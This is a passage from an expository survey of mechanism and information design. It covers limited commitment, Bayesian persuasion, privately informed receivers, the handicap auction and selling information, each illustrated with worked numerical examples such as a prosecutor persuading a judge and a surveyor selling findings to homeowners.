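### Publishing a belief

The device's messages matter to the employer only because of what she learns from them about the worker. After "1" she is certain that he is type 1, and after "2" she believes that he is type 1 with probability 35/207, or about 0.17. In *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, Doval and Skreta (2022) prove a general version of this observation for one agent and any number of periods, finite or infinite.

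In Doval and Skreta's model, the principal commits in each period to a mechanism for that period only. The agent reports privately, and the mechanism publishes a message and an allocation, such as a sale at a certain price. Doval and Skreta prove that any equilibrium outcome of a game with richer messages can also be reached with mechanisms in which the agent reports his type and the published message is a belief that assigns a probability to each possible type. In equilibrium, the agent takes part and tells the truth, and the published belief is the one the principal should hold. This result restores the truthful-report property, provided that the principal doesn't see the report.

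Let f(t) be the prior probability of type t, and let β(μ | t) be the probability that the mechanism publishes the belief μ after the report t. The published belief has to satisfy Bayes' rule:

μ(t) = f(t) β(μ | t) / Σ_t′ f(t′) β(μ | t′).

The agent must also be willing to take part and to report honestly, given what he expects to follow each belief. Commitment would let the principal choose her later decisions freely, but without it they must satisfy sequential rationality, meaning that whatever she does after publishing μ must be best for her at that point, given that she believes μ.

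In the seller's best mechanism for the Monday and Tuesday sale, there is no sale on Monday if the buyer reports "1". If he reports "3", the mechanism tosses a fair coin. On heads, it sells him the item at 3 and publishes the belief that he is certainly type 3. On tails, there is no sale. Whenever there is no sale, it publishes the belief that he is type 3 with probability 1/3. Sequential rationality allows the seller to charge 3 on Tuesday only if this probability is at least 1/3. If the coin came up heads 60% of the time, the probability would be 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, and she would cut her price to 1. A type-3 buyer would then report "1" and wait. With the fair coin she earns 1.425, which is 0.075 less than she would earn if she could commit.

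A published message only needs to convey information about the agent's type. The mechanism can randomise the allocation separately once it has chosen a belief, and a public random draw can select which of several equilibria the players play next. The agent also knows what he reported to earlier mechanisms. If those reports affect his later behaviour, he must be indifferent between the alternatives, and Doval and Skreta construct another equilibrium with the same outcome in which he ignores them.

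In an earlier version of the paper, Doval and Skreta (2020) give another reason for using beliefs about the agent's type, which is that they don't refer to other mechanisms. The mechanism could instead recommend what the principal should do in every later period, but with no last period it would have to describe future mechanisms, whose messages describe mechanisms further in the future. Competing principals face the same kind of regress when they ask agents about one another's offers.

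The wider choice of mechanisms can change which one is best. Vasiliki Skreta showed in 2006 that a seller with two periods and a continuum of possible buyer values should post a price in each period, if she sees the message the buyer chooses. Doval and Skreta find that if a device hides the message from her, she can sometimes earn more by rationing. Some buyers who are willing to pay in the first period don't get the item, so demand stays strong in the second and she has less reason to cut her price. Over an infinite horizon with only two possible values, they find that posted prices are optimal again and rationing does equally well.

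Doval and Skreta still assume that the principal follows the rules of the mechanism she is running. Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li drop even this assumption. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) summarises their result as a trilemma. A revenue-maximising auction cannot have all three of these properties: it takes place in a single round, honest bidding is a dominant strategy, and the auctioneer has no profitable way to cheat undetected.

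### When only the principal knows how far she can commit

In all these models, everyone knows what the principal can and cannot promise. Hongcheng Li's *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (2026) studies a principal who has private information about what she can promise. In the main example, the principal is a borrower who offers an interest rate r, and an investor decides how much to lend. Lending i costs the investor i + i²/2 and is worth 2i to the borrower. She then either repays i + ri or defaults, in which case a court gives her endowment to the investor. The larger her endowment, the more she loses by defaulting, and so the more she can credibly promise.

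An investor who is sure of repayment lends an amount i equal to the offered rate r. If he knows that the principal's endowment is 0.1, the highest rate she can credibly offer is about 0.09, which earns her 0.083. With an endowment of 0.75 or more, she offers a rate of 0.5 and earns 0.25.

Now suppose that only the borrower knows her endowment, which is 0.75 with probability 0.8 and 0.1 otherwise. These two offers are no longer an equilibrium, because a poor borrower would offer 0.5, receive the larger loan and default. In one equilibrium, both types offer 0.5 and the investor lends 0.2. A rich borrower repays 0.3 and earns 0.1, while a poor one defaults and earns 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

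Li rules this out with the Intuitive Criterion, a restriction on beliefs that In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed in 1987. After an unexpected offer, the investor must exclude any type who would lose by making it, whatever he believed, if another type could gain. Suppose a borrower offers slightly less than 0.2. Even an investor who was sure of repayment would lend only that amount. A poor borrower would still default, and would earn a little less than her current 0.3. A rich one could earn about 0.16 instead of 0.1. The investor must therefore conclude that the borrower is rich. The offer is then profitable for a rich borrower, so the equilibrium fails the criterion.

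The same reasoning rules out every equilibrium in which some borrowers repay and others default on the same offer. In the only outcome left, both types offer about 0.09 and earn 0.083. Li proves more generally that every type of principal earns what she would earn if everyone knew she was the type with the least commitment power. This holds whatever the prior, even if only one borrower in a million is poor.

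The result depends heavily on the Intuitive Criterion. Both types of borrower and the investor would be better off in the equilibrium it rejects. Earlier studies of principals with private information and limited commitment reach the opposite conclusion. They look at repeated relationships and select equilibria that are good for the principal or for both sides, and Li suggests that either the repetition or the choice of equilibrium explains the difference.

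If Li's prediction is right, disclosing information about borrowers helps only when it rules out the weakest type. A credit rating agency that finds many grades costly to use should then sort borrowers into ordered bands, and each borrower would get the terms that suit the weakest member of her band.

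## A principal who controls what the agent learns, from 2007

A principal who cannot change the agent's payoffs may still be able to control what the agent learns. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a principal whose only instrument is a signalling scheme about a hidden state. In its main example, the principal is a prosecutor, the agent is a judge, and the hidden state is whether the defendant is guilty.

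### The prosecutor and the judge

The judge gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one. The prosecutor gets 1 for every conviction. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and the law obliges her to report the full result.

Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always uncovers the truth, he convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that gives the result "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. "Guilty" then has probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and half of the defendants who get this result are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them. He therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although he knows that only 30% are guilty.

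No other investigation can raise this figure. The judge convicts only if his posterior belief in guilt is at least 1/2, and his average posterior must equal the prior, 0.3, so he convicts with probability at most 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. To find this limit in general, Kamenica and Gentzkow plot the principal's expected payoff against the agent's belief, then draw the lowest concave curve that never falls below the plot. The height of the curve at the prior is her best payoff. Here the curve rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 1/2, so its height at 0.3 is 0.6.

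The prosecutor's commitment is essential. If she could choose what to report after seeing the result, she would always report "guilty", and the judge would learn nothing from her.

The prosecutor needs only two signals because the judge has only two actions. Suppose an investigation could find "strong" evidence, which raises his belief to 0.9, or "weak" evidence, which raises it to 0.6. He convicts in both cases, so she can report "convict" for both. His belief is then somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9, and he still convicts. Any principal can merge signals this way to reduce her scheme to one recommendation per action. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this closely analogous to the revelation principle, but the revelation principle takes the players' information as given, while the prosecutor chooses what the judge will know.

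### Judges who differ in strictness

Now suppose the judge is lenient or strict with equal probability, and only he knows which. Both types gain 1 from convicting a guilty defendant and nothing from acquitting. A lenient judge loses 1 from convicting an innocent defendant, and a strict one loses 3, so a strict judge convicts only if he believes the probability of guilt is at least 3/4.

If the prosecutor knew the judge's type, she could get convictions 60% of the time from a lenient judge and 0.3/0.75 = 40% of the time from a strict one, for an average of 50%. But she can't get this by asking him how strict he is, because a lenient judge would claim to be strict. He gains nothing on average from the investigation meant for him, since half of the people he convicts are innocent, but he would gain 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from the one meant for a strict judge.

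She could instead run the strict judge's investigation for everyone, which gets her 40%. Asking the judge whether he is strict or lenient cannot improve on this. Let g be the probability that the defendant is guilty and a strict judge convicts, and let y be the probability that the defendant is innocent and a strict judge convicts. A strict judge is willing to convict only if g ≥ 3y, and g is at most 0.3, so y is at most 0.1. A lenient judge can get g − y by claiming to be strict, so he must get at least that much from the investigation meant for him. This limits his probability of a wrongful conviction to 0.3 − g + y and his total probability of convicting to 0.6 − g + y. Adding the strict judge's g + y gives 0.6 + 2y, which is at most 0.8, so the average is at most 40%.

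### The linear program for an agent whose report does not bind him

In general, the agent can lie about his type and then ignore the recommendation he receives. *Persuading a Credible Agent* (Gan, Ghosh and Teh, 2024) calls such an agent non-credible, whereas a credible agent must act as the type he reported would. With a non-credible agent, the principal's problem is a version of Myerson's 1982 program in which she recommends an action but makes no decision of her own.

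Suppose the agent's type is independent of the state. Let f(t) be the probability of type t and p(θ) the probability of state θ. Let π(a | θ, t) be the probability that she recommends action a in state θ after the report t. As before, U is her payoff, V is the agent's, and a plan δ names the action he takes after each recommendation. She chooses the probabilities π to

maximise Σ_t f(t) Σ_{θ,a} p(θ) π(a | θ, t) U(θ, a)

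subject to, for all types t and t′ and all plans δ,

Σ_{θ,a} p(θ) π(a | θ, t) V(θ, a, t) ≥ Σ_{θ,a} p(θ) π(a | θ, t′) V(θ, δ(a), t).

The constraint rules out double deviations, in which the agent lies and then disobeys. With ten actions, there are 10¹⁰ plans for how to respond to each recommendation. With ten types, there are 100 pairs of true and reported types, which makes a trillion inequalities.

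Fortunately, a liar can choose his best response to each recommendation separately, so nobody needs to list whole plans. Gan and colleagues add a variable z(t, t′, a) for the most that type t can get from the recommendation a after reporting t′:

z(t, t′, a) ≥ Σ_θ p(θ) π(a | θ, t′) V(θ, b, t) for every action b.

They then replace the right side of the original constraint with Σ_a z(t, t′, a). The trillion inequalities become 10,100, and a computer can solve the program in time polynomial in the numbers of types, actions and states.

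Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2022) also prove in *Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design* that this problem is tractable. By the same averaging argument as in Myerson's setting, the principal can merge any two signals that lead an honest agent to take the same action. One truthful report followed by one recommendation is therefore optimal, and Gan and colleagues note that further rounds of communication are redundant.

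### A principal who cannot ask

A principal often has to send her signal without asking the agent anything, for example when she prints a label or makes a public announcement. This can cost her a great deal. Suppose a saleswoman earns a commission of 1 per sale on a product with a fixed price. The product is perfect, slow or noisy with equal probability. Half of all customers mainly mind noise, and the other half mainly mind slowness. Their payoffs from buying are:

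| Customer | Perfect | Slow | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minds noise | 1 | −1 | −4 |
| Minds slowness | 1 | −4 | −1 |

If she can ask each customer which fault he minds most, she offers to tell him only whether the product has that fault. A customer who minds noise most and hears "not noisy" thinks the product is equally likely to be perfect or slow. He expects a payoff of (1 − 1)/2 = 0 and buys. If he claimed to mind slowness most and heard "not slow", he would expect (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5 and decline, so he gains nothing by lying. She makes a sale with probability 2/3.

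If she cannot ask, her best label recommends every perfect product and one in five of the faulty ones. Both types are then only just willing to buy, and she sells with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/5 = 7/15. A label that appeals to only one type could recommend more faulty products, but she would lose half of her customers.

The best label is easy to find in this example but not in general. If the principal can ask the agent's type, she needs one signal per action for each reported type. If she can't, each signal has to specify an action for every type, and with two actions and thirty types there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations. Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Persuasion*, prove that finding a good scheme is NP-hard even if the principal knows that all types are equally likely. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, it is still NP-hard to guarantee a payoff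 within 0.99 of the best, or within any other fixed distance below 1. A related result in *Algorithmic Bayesian persuasion with combinatorial actions* (2021) covers agents with only two actions.

*On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities* (Xu, 2019) studies a public announcement to many listeners, who each choose between two actions and don't affect one another. If the principal cares only about the share of listeners who take a particular one of the two actions, this is the same problem as persuading a single agent of unknown type, with each listener standing for one type. Coming within any constant factor of the principal's best payoff is NP-hard, a result Xu credits to *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities* (Dughmi and Xu, 2016).

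Unless P = NP, there is therefore no limit to the factor by which asking can increase her payoff. If that factor were never more than ten, for example, the linear program above would quickly estimate her best payoff without asking to within a factor of ten, and computing such an estimate is NP-hard.

The difficulty comes from having many states as well as many types. Xu gives an efficient method for any fixed number of states. With three states, the possible beliefs form a triangle, and each type switches actions at a straight line across it. Thirty lines divide the triangle into at most 466 regions, so at most 466 of the billion combinations of actions are possible, and the principal can check each one.

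### When asking adds nothing

Asking the agent for his type helped the saleswoman but not the prosecutor. In *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2017) identify a class of problems in which it never helps. The state ω and the type r are independent numbers between 0 and 1. The agent gets ω − r if he acts and 0 if he doesn't. The principal gets 1 if he acts, plus a multiple of his payoff, and that multiple may depend on his type. They prove that whatever she can achieve by asking for his type, she can also achieve with a single scheme that sends every type the same signals.

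Suppose, for example, that ω is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the agent can choose one of two reports. The first shows whether ω is above 0.4, and the second shows whether it is above 0.6. An agent with a cost of r who acts only on good news expects a payoff of 0.42 − 0.6r from the first and 0.32 − 0.4r from the second. He therefore chooses the first if his cost is below 0.5 and the second if it is above.

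The principal can replace this menu with one report of whether ω is below 0.4, between 0.4 and 0.6, or above 0.6. The average states in these bands are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. An agent with a cost of 0.3 acts in both upper bands, just as he did when told only that ω was above 0.4. An agent with a cost of 0.7 acts only in the top band, as before.

For the general proof, Kolotilin and colleagues plot the agent's expected payoff against his type. Each way of using the principal's signals gives a straight line, and every type picks the highest line, so the payoff curve is convex. This curve cannot lie below the curve for no information or above the curve for full information. They show that, for each convex curve between these two, there is a single scheme that generates it. The slope of the curve gives the probability that each type acts, so the curve also determines the principal's payoff.

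Both restrictions matter. The agent needs to know only the average state because payoffs are linear, and he only compares that average with his own cutoff because he has two actions. Double deviations aren't a problem, because an agent who ignores the recommendation and always acts does no better than if he had claimed a cost of 0 and obeyed, and one who never acts does no better than if he had claimed a cost of 1.

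The saleswoman's customers disagree about which fault is worse, so they cannot all decide from the same average. Kolotilin and colleagues show in a supplement that asking can help even if all types rank three states in the same order, as long as payoffs are not linear in any common measure of the state. With only two states, asking never helps if all types prefer to act in the same state, as the prosecutor's two types of judge do.

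With three actions, asking can help even if payoffs are linear. Suppose a shopkeeper orders zero, one or two crates of a product, and each crate earns him the state ω minus a cutoff that depends on his type:

| Shopkeeper | Cutoff for the first crate | Cutoff for the second crate |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Type 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Type 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The supplier offers two reports. One divides the states at 0.2 and 0.6, which is ideal for type 1, and the other divides them at 0.4 and 0.8, which is ideal for type 3. Type 2 earns 0.0125 less with either report than he would with full information. A single report that served types 1 and 3 as well would have to show all four dividing points, and type 2 would then earn only 0.0025 less than with full information. Offering a choice therefore lets the supplier keep type 2 less well informed. Kolotilin and colleagues construct a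 case in which a principal who wants the agent to take the highest action earns strictly more by offering such a choice.

The main application is government censorship. Each news outlet endorses the government if the state of affairs is above the outlet's threshold, and each reader then decides whether to support the government. If readers' types follow a log-concave distribution, such as a bell curve, the government does best to permit every outlet whose threshold is below a certain level and ban the more critical ones. The government would not gain by also restricting each reader to a single outlet that the reader chooses.

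The agent's type can also be something he knows about the state. Guo and a co-author (2017) study an agent who has private information about a project's quality and decides whether to accept it. In the best scheme, each type accepts on an interval of states, and a more optimistic type's interval contains that of a less optimistic type. The principal cannot improve on this scheme by asking the agent for his type.

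### Selling before the buyer learns his value

*Optimal Information Disclosure in Auctions and the Handicap Auction* (Eső and Szentes, 2007) studies a seller who can use prices as well as information. The buyers start with estimates of what an item is worth to them. The seller can let them learn more, for instance by trying the item, but doesn't see what they learn.

For example, suppose a single buyer's estimate of the item's value is 3 or 2, with equal probability, and only he knows which. If he tries the item, he finds that its value to him is 2 higher or 2 lower than his estimate, again with equal probability. If the seller doesn't let him try it, she can charge 2 and always sell. If she lets him try it and then names a price, her best price is 4, which he pays half the time, so her expected revenue is again 2.

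She earns more if she asks him to choose between two contracts before he tries the item. He can buy it outright for 2.5, or pay 1 now for the right to buy it for 2 later. A buyer with an estimate of 2 takes the second contract. Half the time his value is 4 and he buys, so he expects 1/2 × (4 − 2) − 1 = 0. A buyer with an estimate of 3 expects 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 from buying outright and 1/2 × (5 − 2) − 1 = 0.5 from the second contract, so he is willing to buy outright. The seller expects 2.5 from him and 1 + 1/2 × 2 = 2 from the other type, an average of 2.25.

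The seller would earn no more if she observed the trial's result herself. A buyer with an estimate of 3 could still claim an estimate of 2. He would then receive the item half the time, at a price set for someone who values it 1 less, so the false claim would again be worth 0.5 to him.

Eső and Szentes prove that a seller who maximises revenue releases all the information she can, and earns as much as if she could observe the part that is new to the buyers. With one buyer, she offers a menu of call options like the second contract. With several, she runs what they call a "handicap auction". In the first round, each buyer chooses a price premium from a menu in which smaller premiums cost more. The seller then releases the information, and the buyers bid. The winner pays his premium plus the second-highest bid (or just the premium if no other bid is positive).

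This differs from adding a round of talk. When the principal knows the state and reports are free, she loses nothing by withholding a signal until the agent has reported. Here only the buyer can discover how much he likes the item, so the seller would lose that information if she withheld it. The buyer therefore has to report twice, first his estimate and then, by buying or declining, what he has learned.

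### A reading that only the principal can decode

Selling can be simpler if the buyer initially knows nothing about his value. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and the item costs the seller 40. She can let him learn only whether his value is above 40, and charge 70 if it is. She then captures the whole gain from trade, as Ivanov (2022) notes in *Perfect Robust Implementation by Private Information Design*, citing a 2006 paper by Saak. She doesn't capture the whole gain this way if the buyer dislikes risk, because he would pay less than 70 for an uncertain value.

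In Ivanov's solution, the principal chooses the agent's signalling scheme at random and keeps her choice secret. Suppose a seller has a device that gives a reading between 0 and 100, which only the buyer can see. She tosses a coin to decide whether it shows the item's quality q, which is also what the buyer would pay for it, or 100 − q, and she doesn't tell him which. He reports the reading, and she works out the quality and charges him exactly that amount.

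If the reading is 70, the buyer thinks that the quality is equally likely to be 70 or 30. If he reports 60, he gains 10 under the first setting, because he pays 60 for a quality of 70. Under the second, he loses 10, because he pays 40 for a quality of 30. On average, a buyer who is neutral about risk gains nothing by lying, and one who dislikes risk is worse off. The seller doesn't need to know how much the buyer dislikes risk. Ivanov suggests using the same method in staff surveys that a middle manager has to pass on. Half of the surveys would ask for a score for effectiveness and half for ineffectiveness, so a manager who inflated the scores would risk making his department look worse.

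Ivanov proves that the principal can reach her ideal outcome in this way if that outcome always moves in one direction as the state rises and the agent's payoff meets a separability condition. The condition is that, near her ideal outcome, a small change in the outcome affects the agent's payoff by the product of two factors, one that depends only on the state and one that depends only on his type. In the sales example, the buyer's type may affect his attitude to risk but not what he is willing to pay, so the result doesn't cover a buyer who privately values a working item at 3 or 1. Ivanov says that extracting the full gain from privately informed buyers is generally impossible, even when payoffs are linear in money.

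In earlier work by Krähmer, the seller instead detects false reports. Each scheme has its own set of possible signals, and only the seller knows that set, so a buyer who lies may report a signal that was not possible. The method works when the buyer starts with no private information.

In both methods, the agent makes one honest report on his signal, so the revelation principle holds once the schemes are in place. The principal gains by changing what the agent knows when he makes that report. Exchanging more messages about an ordinary signal, whose meaning the agent already understands, would not have the same effect.

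### A principal who chooses what to learn herself

In *Mechanism Design with Endogenous Principal Learning* (Clark and Li, 2024), the principal chooses what she herself will learn after she commits to a mechanism. She cannot prove what she has learned, so the mechanism must give her a reason to report it honestly. As with limited commitment, knowing more can therefore hurt her.

In the paper's example, a supplier can sell a manufacturer an old product or a new one at fixed prices. The old product is worth 10 to the supplier and −2 to the manufacturer. The new one is worth 3, 9 or 20 to the supplier, with equal probability, and 1 to the manufacturer. The manufacturer takes part only if his expected payoff is at least 0, so the supplier can deliver the old product at most a third of the time.

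Ideally, she would deliver the old product only when the new one is worth 3 to her. But if she learns the exact value, she also prefers the old product when the new one is worth 9. At either value, she would make whichever report gave the old product the best chance, so the mechanism has to treat 3 and 9 alike. It can deliver the old product only half the time in each case, and she expects (6.5 + 9.5 + 20)/3 = 12. She does better if she learns only whether the value is 3. If it isn't, the new product is worth 14.5 on average, so she prefers to deliver it. She then expects (10 + 9 + 20)/3 = 13.

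Adjustable prices would also solve the problem. If she discounts the old product by 2 and charges 1 extra for the new one, the old product is worth 8 to her and the new one is worth 4, 10 or 21. She can then learn the new product's exact value and still prefer the old product only when the new one was worth 3 before the price change. She again expects 13.

Clark and Li prove that it is optimal for the principal to learn everything if payments are adjustable and each side's information is independent and affects only its own payoff. The same is true if there are only two possible facts to learn. Learning everything may not be optimal if what she learns also affects the agent's payoff. Suppose a product's quality is low, middle or high, with equal probability. Supplying it costs the principal 3, 4 or 8, and it is worth 1, 5 or 7 to the agent, so trade is worthwhile only at middle quality. If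 she learns the exact quality, she would also supply low quality at any price that covers her cost of 4, so they can't trade. If she learns only whether the quality is middle, she can charge 5. She won't supply the other two qualities at that price because they cost her 5.5 on average.

The principal's best scheme may need more signals than there are states, because she sometimes has to mix states at random so that she has no incentive to lie. In ordinary persuasion, she never needs more signals than states.

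When information arrives over time, the agent's actions can affect how much there is to learn. A firm that tells its salesman how the market is doing may help him now but remove his reason to survey customers for later. Tian (2026), in *A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions*, lets the principal choose contracts, the technology that produces information, and rules for disclosing it. Tian shows that choosing the best disclosure for each period separately may not be best overall, because disclosure today changes what agents do to produce information later.

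Tian proves that truthful mechanisms can still reproduce the equilibrium outcomes of more complicated ones, under conditions on how actions and information generate outcomes. But the agents may have to report their entire private histories, because reports of their current types can leave out earlier hidden actions that affect what happens next. In an application to financial contracts, the best policy may be to disclose all, some or none of the evidence, depending on its value and the cost of producing it.

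## Selling information to a buyer who can walk away, from 2012

A surveyor who has inspected a house can sell her findings to the owner. But once he has heard them, he has no reason to pay, and if he has to pay first, he must judge their value without knowing what they are. *Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Information* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Paes Leme, 2012) examines how this problem affects the revelation principle. The seller never loses by asking for the buyer's type at the start, so the truthful-report property holds. But the one-round property can fail, because she sometimes earns more by alternating disclosures and payments than by disclosing everything at once.

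### Buyers who stay and buyers who leave

The seller learns the state ω and the buyer learns his type t. The type can include a private clue about the state, in which case the two are correlated. The buyer later chooses an action, and his payoff depends on the action, the state and his type. The seller cares only about revenue. Before either side learns anything, she commits to a protocol, a finite tree of steps. At each step, the buyer sends a message, the seller sends a message with probabilities that depend on the state, or a fixed sum of money changes hands. These steps can come in any order.

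A committed buyer decides at the start whether to take part. If he does, he may lie, but he makes every payment the protocol requires. An uncommitted buyer can leave at any point and keep what he has learned. The seller always follows the protocol, unlike the principals with limited commitment discussed earlier.

The simplest protocol is to write the state on paper, seal it in an envelope and offer it at a fixed price. The seller must set the price without using what she knows, because a price that depended on the contents would reveal them. With n types of buyer, a well-chosen price earns at least 1/n of the best possible revenue, but Babaioff and colleagues construct cases in which it earns little more than that. A seller of information has many options that a seller of goods lacks. For instance, if she knows the answers to two yes-or-no questions, she can sell only the information about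 whether the answers match.

### When one round is enough

The simulation argument works here, except that the mechanism can't make the buyer's payments for him. It can send his later messages, but an uncommitted buyer still decides at each payment whether to stay. He has no reason to lie about his type, though a long series of disclosures and payments may still follow his report.

Babaioff and colleagues prove that one disclosure and one payment are enough in two cases, one of which is when the state and the type are independent. In that case, the seller asks for the buyer's type, charges him what that type would have paid on average in the original protocol, and then tells him everything he would have learned by the end of it. The buyer learns nothing until he has paid, so he can't gain by leaving halfway.

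To see where the proof uses independence, let τ(ω, t′) be the average total payment in state ω by a buyer who behaves like type t′. In the original protocol, a buyer of type t who imitated t′ would have expected to pay

Σ_ω P(ω | t) τ(ω, t′).

The new mechanism charges him

Σ_ω P(ω | t′) τ(ω, t′).

If the state and the type are independent, every type assigns the same probabilities to the states, so the fixed fee equals what a liar would have expected to pay, and lying is no more attractive than before. If they are correlated, the fee may be lower than that amount, and the buyer may then gain by lying.

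In the other case, the buyer is committed, so the seller can disclose first and charge afterwards, with a payment that depends on what she disclosed. She doesn't have to work out an average, so each type expects to pay exactly what he would have paid in the original protocol, whether he is honest or not. In both cases, a computer can find the best mechanism in time polynomial in the numbers of states and types.

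### What correlation is worth

Payments that depend on the disclosure can be very profitable. In an example from Babaioff and colleagues, a buyer can try one of two keys, 0 or 1, on a locked box, and the seller knows which key opens it. A type-1 buyer values the contents at 3 and thinks key 0 is right with probability 0.4, while a type-2 buyer values them at 5 and puts that probability at 0.6. The types are equally likely. Without help, each picks the key he thinks more likely and succeeds 60% of the time, so the answer is worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 to type 1 and 0.4 × 5 = 2 to type 2.

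The seller can offer both types the same contract. She names the right key, then charges 3.6 if it is key 0 and pays the buyer 0.4 if it is key 1. Type 1 expects to pay 0.4 × 3.6 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 1.2, and type 2 expects to pay 0.6 × 3.6 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 2, which is what the answer is worth to each. The seller can extract the full value this way whenever the types' beliefs about the state are linearly independent. This result adapts earlier work on auctions by Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean.

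However, the payments become enormous if the correlation is weak. Suppose each key is equally likely to be right and the buyer's type tells him nothing about which. The best the seller can do is to charge 1.5 for the answer, which both types will pay. Now suppose that type 1 thinks key 0 is right with probability 0.50002 and type 2 thinks so with probability 0.49998. The seller can suddenly earn 2, but only by charging about 12,501 if key 1 is right and paying the buyer about 12,498 if key 0 is right. (Babaioff and colleagues print figures about twice as large, at which neither type would buy.)

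Neither contract works with a buyer who can walk away, because he will leave as soon as the seller has told him the right key and asks for money.

### The surveyor and the two owners

Babaioff and colleagues use an example with two states and two actions to show that one round may not be enough for an uncommitted buyer. Their payoffs fit the owner of an old house, who must decide whether to keep it:

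| Owner's action | House is rotten (state 0) | House is sound (state 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it (action 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Knocks it down (action 1) | 1 | −8 |

Half of all houses are sound, and the surveyor knows whether this one is. A worried owner has noticed damp, which appears in 60% of rotten houses and 40% of sound ones, so he puts the probability that his house is sound at 0.4. A hopeful owner has noticed no damp and puts it at 0.6. The two types are equally likely.

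An owner who thinks the house is sound with probability q expects q from keeping it and (1 − q) − 8q = 1 − 9q from knocking it down, so he keeps it unless q is below 0.1. Without further information, both types therefore keep it. A fully informed owner always gets 1, so the surveyor's findings are worth 0.6 to the worried owner and 0.4 to the hopeful one.

In a one-round mechanism, the surveyor has to charge in advance, since an owner who has heard her findings will refuse to pay. If she charges 0.4, both types of owner buy and she earns 0.4. If she charges 0.6, only the worried owner buys and she earns 0.3.

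Nor can she earn more by offering the hopeful owner a less informative report at a lower price. A report is useful only if it can persuade the owner to knock the house down. Suppose a message appears with probability a if the house is rotten and with probability b if it is sound. Knocking the house down after this message gains the hopeful owner 0.4a − 5.4b and the worried owner 0.6a − 3.6b, which is at least 1.5 times as much whenever the hopeful owner gains anything. A report worth x to the hopeful owner is therefore worth at least 1.5x to the worried one. If it costs x, the worried owner can gain 0.5x by buying it, so the surveyor can charge him at most 0.6 − 0.5x for the full findings. Her average revenue is then at most

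1/2 × x + 1/2 × (0.6 − 0.5x) = 0.3 + 0.25x,

and x is at most 0.4, so she earns at most 0.4. (Charging the hopeful owner less than x would only lower both prices.)

### A free check before the second price

Now suppose the surveyor offers the owner two options:

- He pays 0.533 in advance and hears her full findings.
- He gets a free preliminary check. If the house is sound, she tells him so with probability 5/6. Otherwise, she offers to tell him her full findings for 0.8.

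Under the second option, the surveyor always asks for money if the house is rotten, and asks one time in six if it is sound. The two types therefore see this option differently:

| | Worried owner | Hopeful owner |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she asks for 0.8 | 0.6 + 0.4 × 1/6 = 2/3 | 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 1/2 |
| His belief that the house is sound if she asks | (0.4 × 1/6) / (2/3) = 0.1 | (0.6 × 1/6) / (1/2) = 0.2 |
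| What the findings are worth to him then | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Expected payment if he stays to the end | 2/3 × 0.8 = 0.5333 | 1/2 × 0.8 = 0.4 |

The hopeful owner won't pay 0.533 for findings that are worth 0.4 to him, so he takes the free check. If the surveyor then asks for 0.8, he pays, because the findings are by then worth exactly that to him. He expects 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 in total, the same as if he had never met her.

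The worried owner could take the free check and leave when she asks for money. One time in three, he would learn that the house is sound and get 1. Otherwise, he would believe it sound with probability 0.1 and expect 0.1 whether he kept it or knocked it down. His average would be 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.1 = 0.4, which he can get without any information. If he instead paid when asked, he would be fully informed for an average payment of 0.5333. The first option gives him the same information for slightly less, 0.533, so he chooses it and expects 0.467.

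The surveyor's expected revenue is

1/2 × 0.533 + 1/2 × 1/2 × 0.8 = 0.4665,

which is about a sixth more than the 0.4 she can earn in one round. Both owners end up fully informed, but the worried one pays more. He can't save money by taking the hopeful owner's option because he thinks it more likely that she will ask him for 0.8. The free check doesn't help either owner decide what to do, but it raises what the hopeful owner will pay for the rest from 0.4 to 0.8.

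The seller could not get the same result by replacing the second option with a single payment. The hopeful owner pays 0.4 on average, but if the seller charged a flat 0.4 in advance, the worried owner would choose that option too.

### More steps, and a limit on what they can earn

The surveyor can earn still more by adding another step. If the free check doesn't clear the house, she offers a second check for 0.373, which clears half of the sound houses that the free one missed. If that check doesn't clear the house either, she offers the full findings for 0.473. The hopeful owner expects to pay 1/2 × 0.373 + 0.45 × 0.473, or just under 0.4, so he is still willing to take part. The worried owner would expect to pay about 0.548 on the same path, and he would do no better by leaving partway. She can therefore raise the price of the first option to 0.548 and earn about 0.474.

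If the owners were committed, she could earn 0.5 by telling the owner her findings and charging him 1 if the house was rotten and nothing if it was sound. The worried owner would expect to pay 0.6 and the hopeful one 0.4, which is exactly what the findings are worth to each.

Babaioff and colleagues prove that if owners are uncommitted and she never pays them, she cannot get arbitrarily close to 0.5, however many steps she adds. To make the worried owner expect to pay 1.5 times as much as the hopeful one, she would have to collect nearly all her money when the owner was almost certain that the house was rotten and had little left to learn. An owner who is 99% sure that it is rotten expects 0.91 from knocking it down and will pay at most 0.09 for certainty.

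### Deposits and refunds

The one-round property fails in this example only because the seller is not allowed to pay the buyer. If refunds are allowed, the surveyor can collect a deposit of 1 from each owner, tell him her findings, and return the deposit if the house is sound. The owner has nothing left to pay after hearing the findings, so he has no reason to leave. The net payments are the same as for a committed owner, and the surveyor earns 0.5 with a single disclosure.

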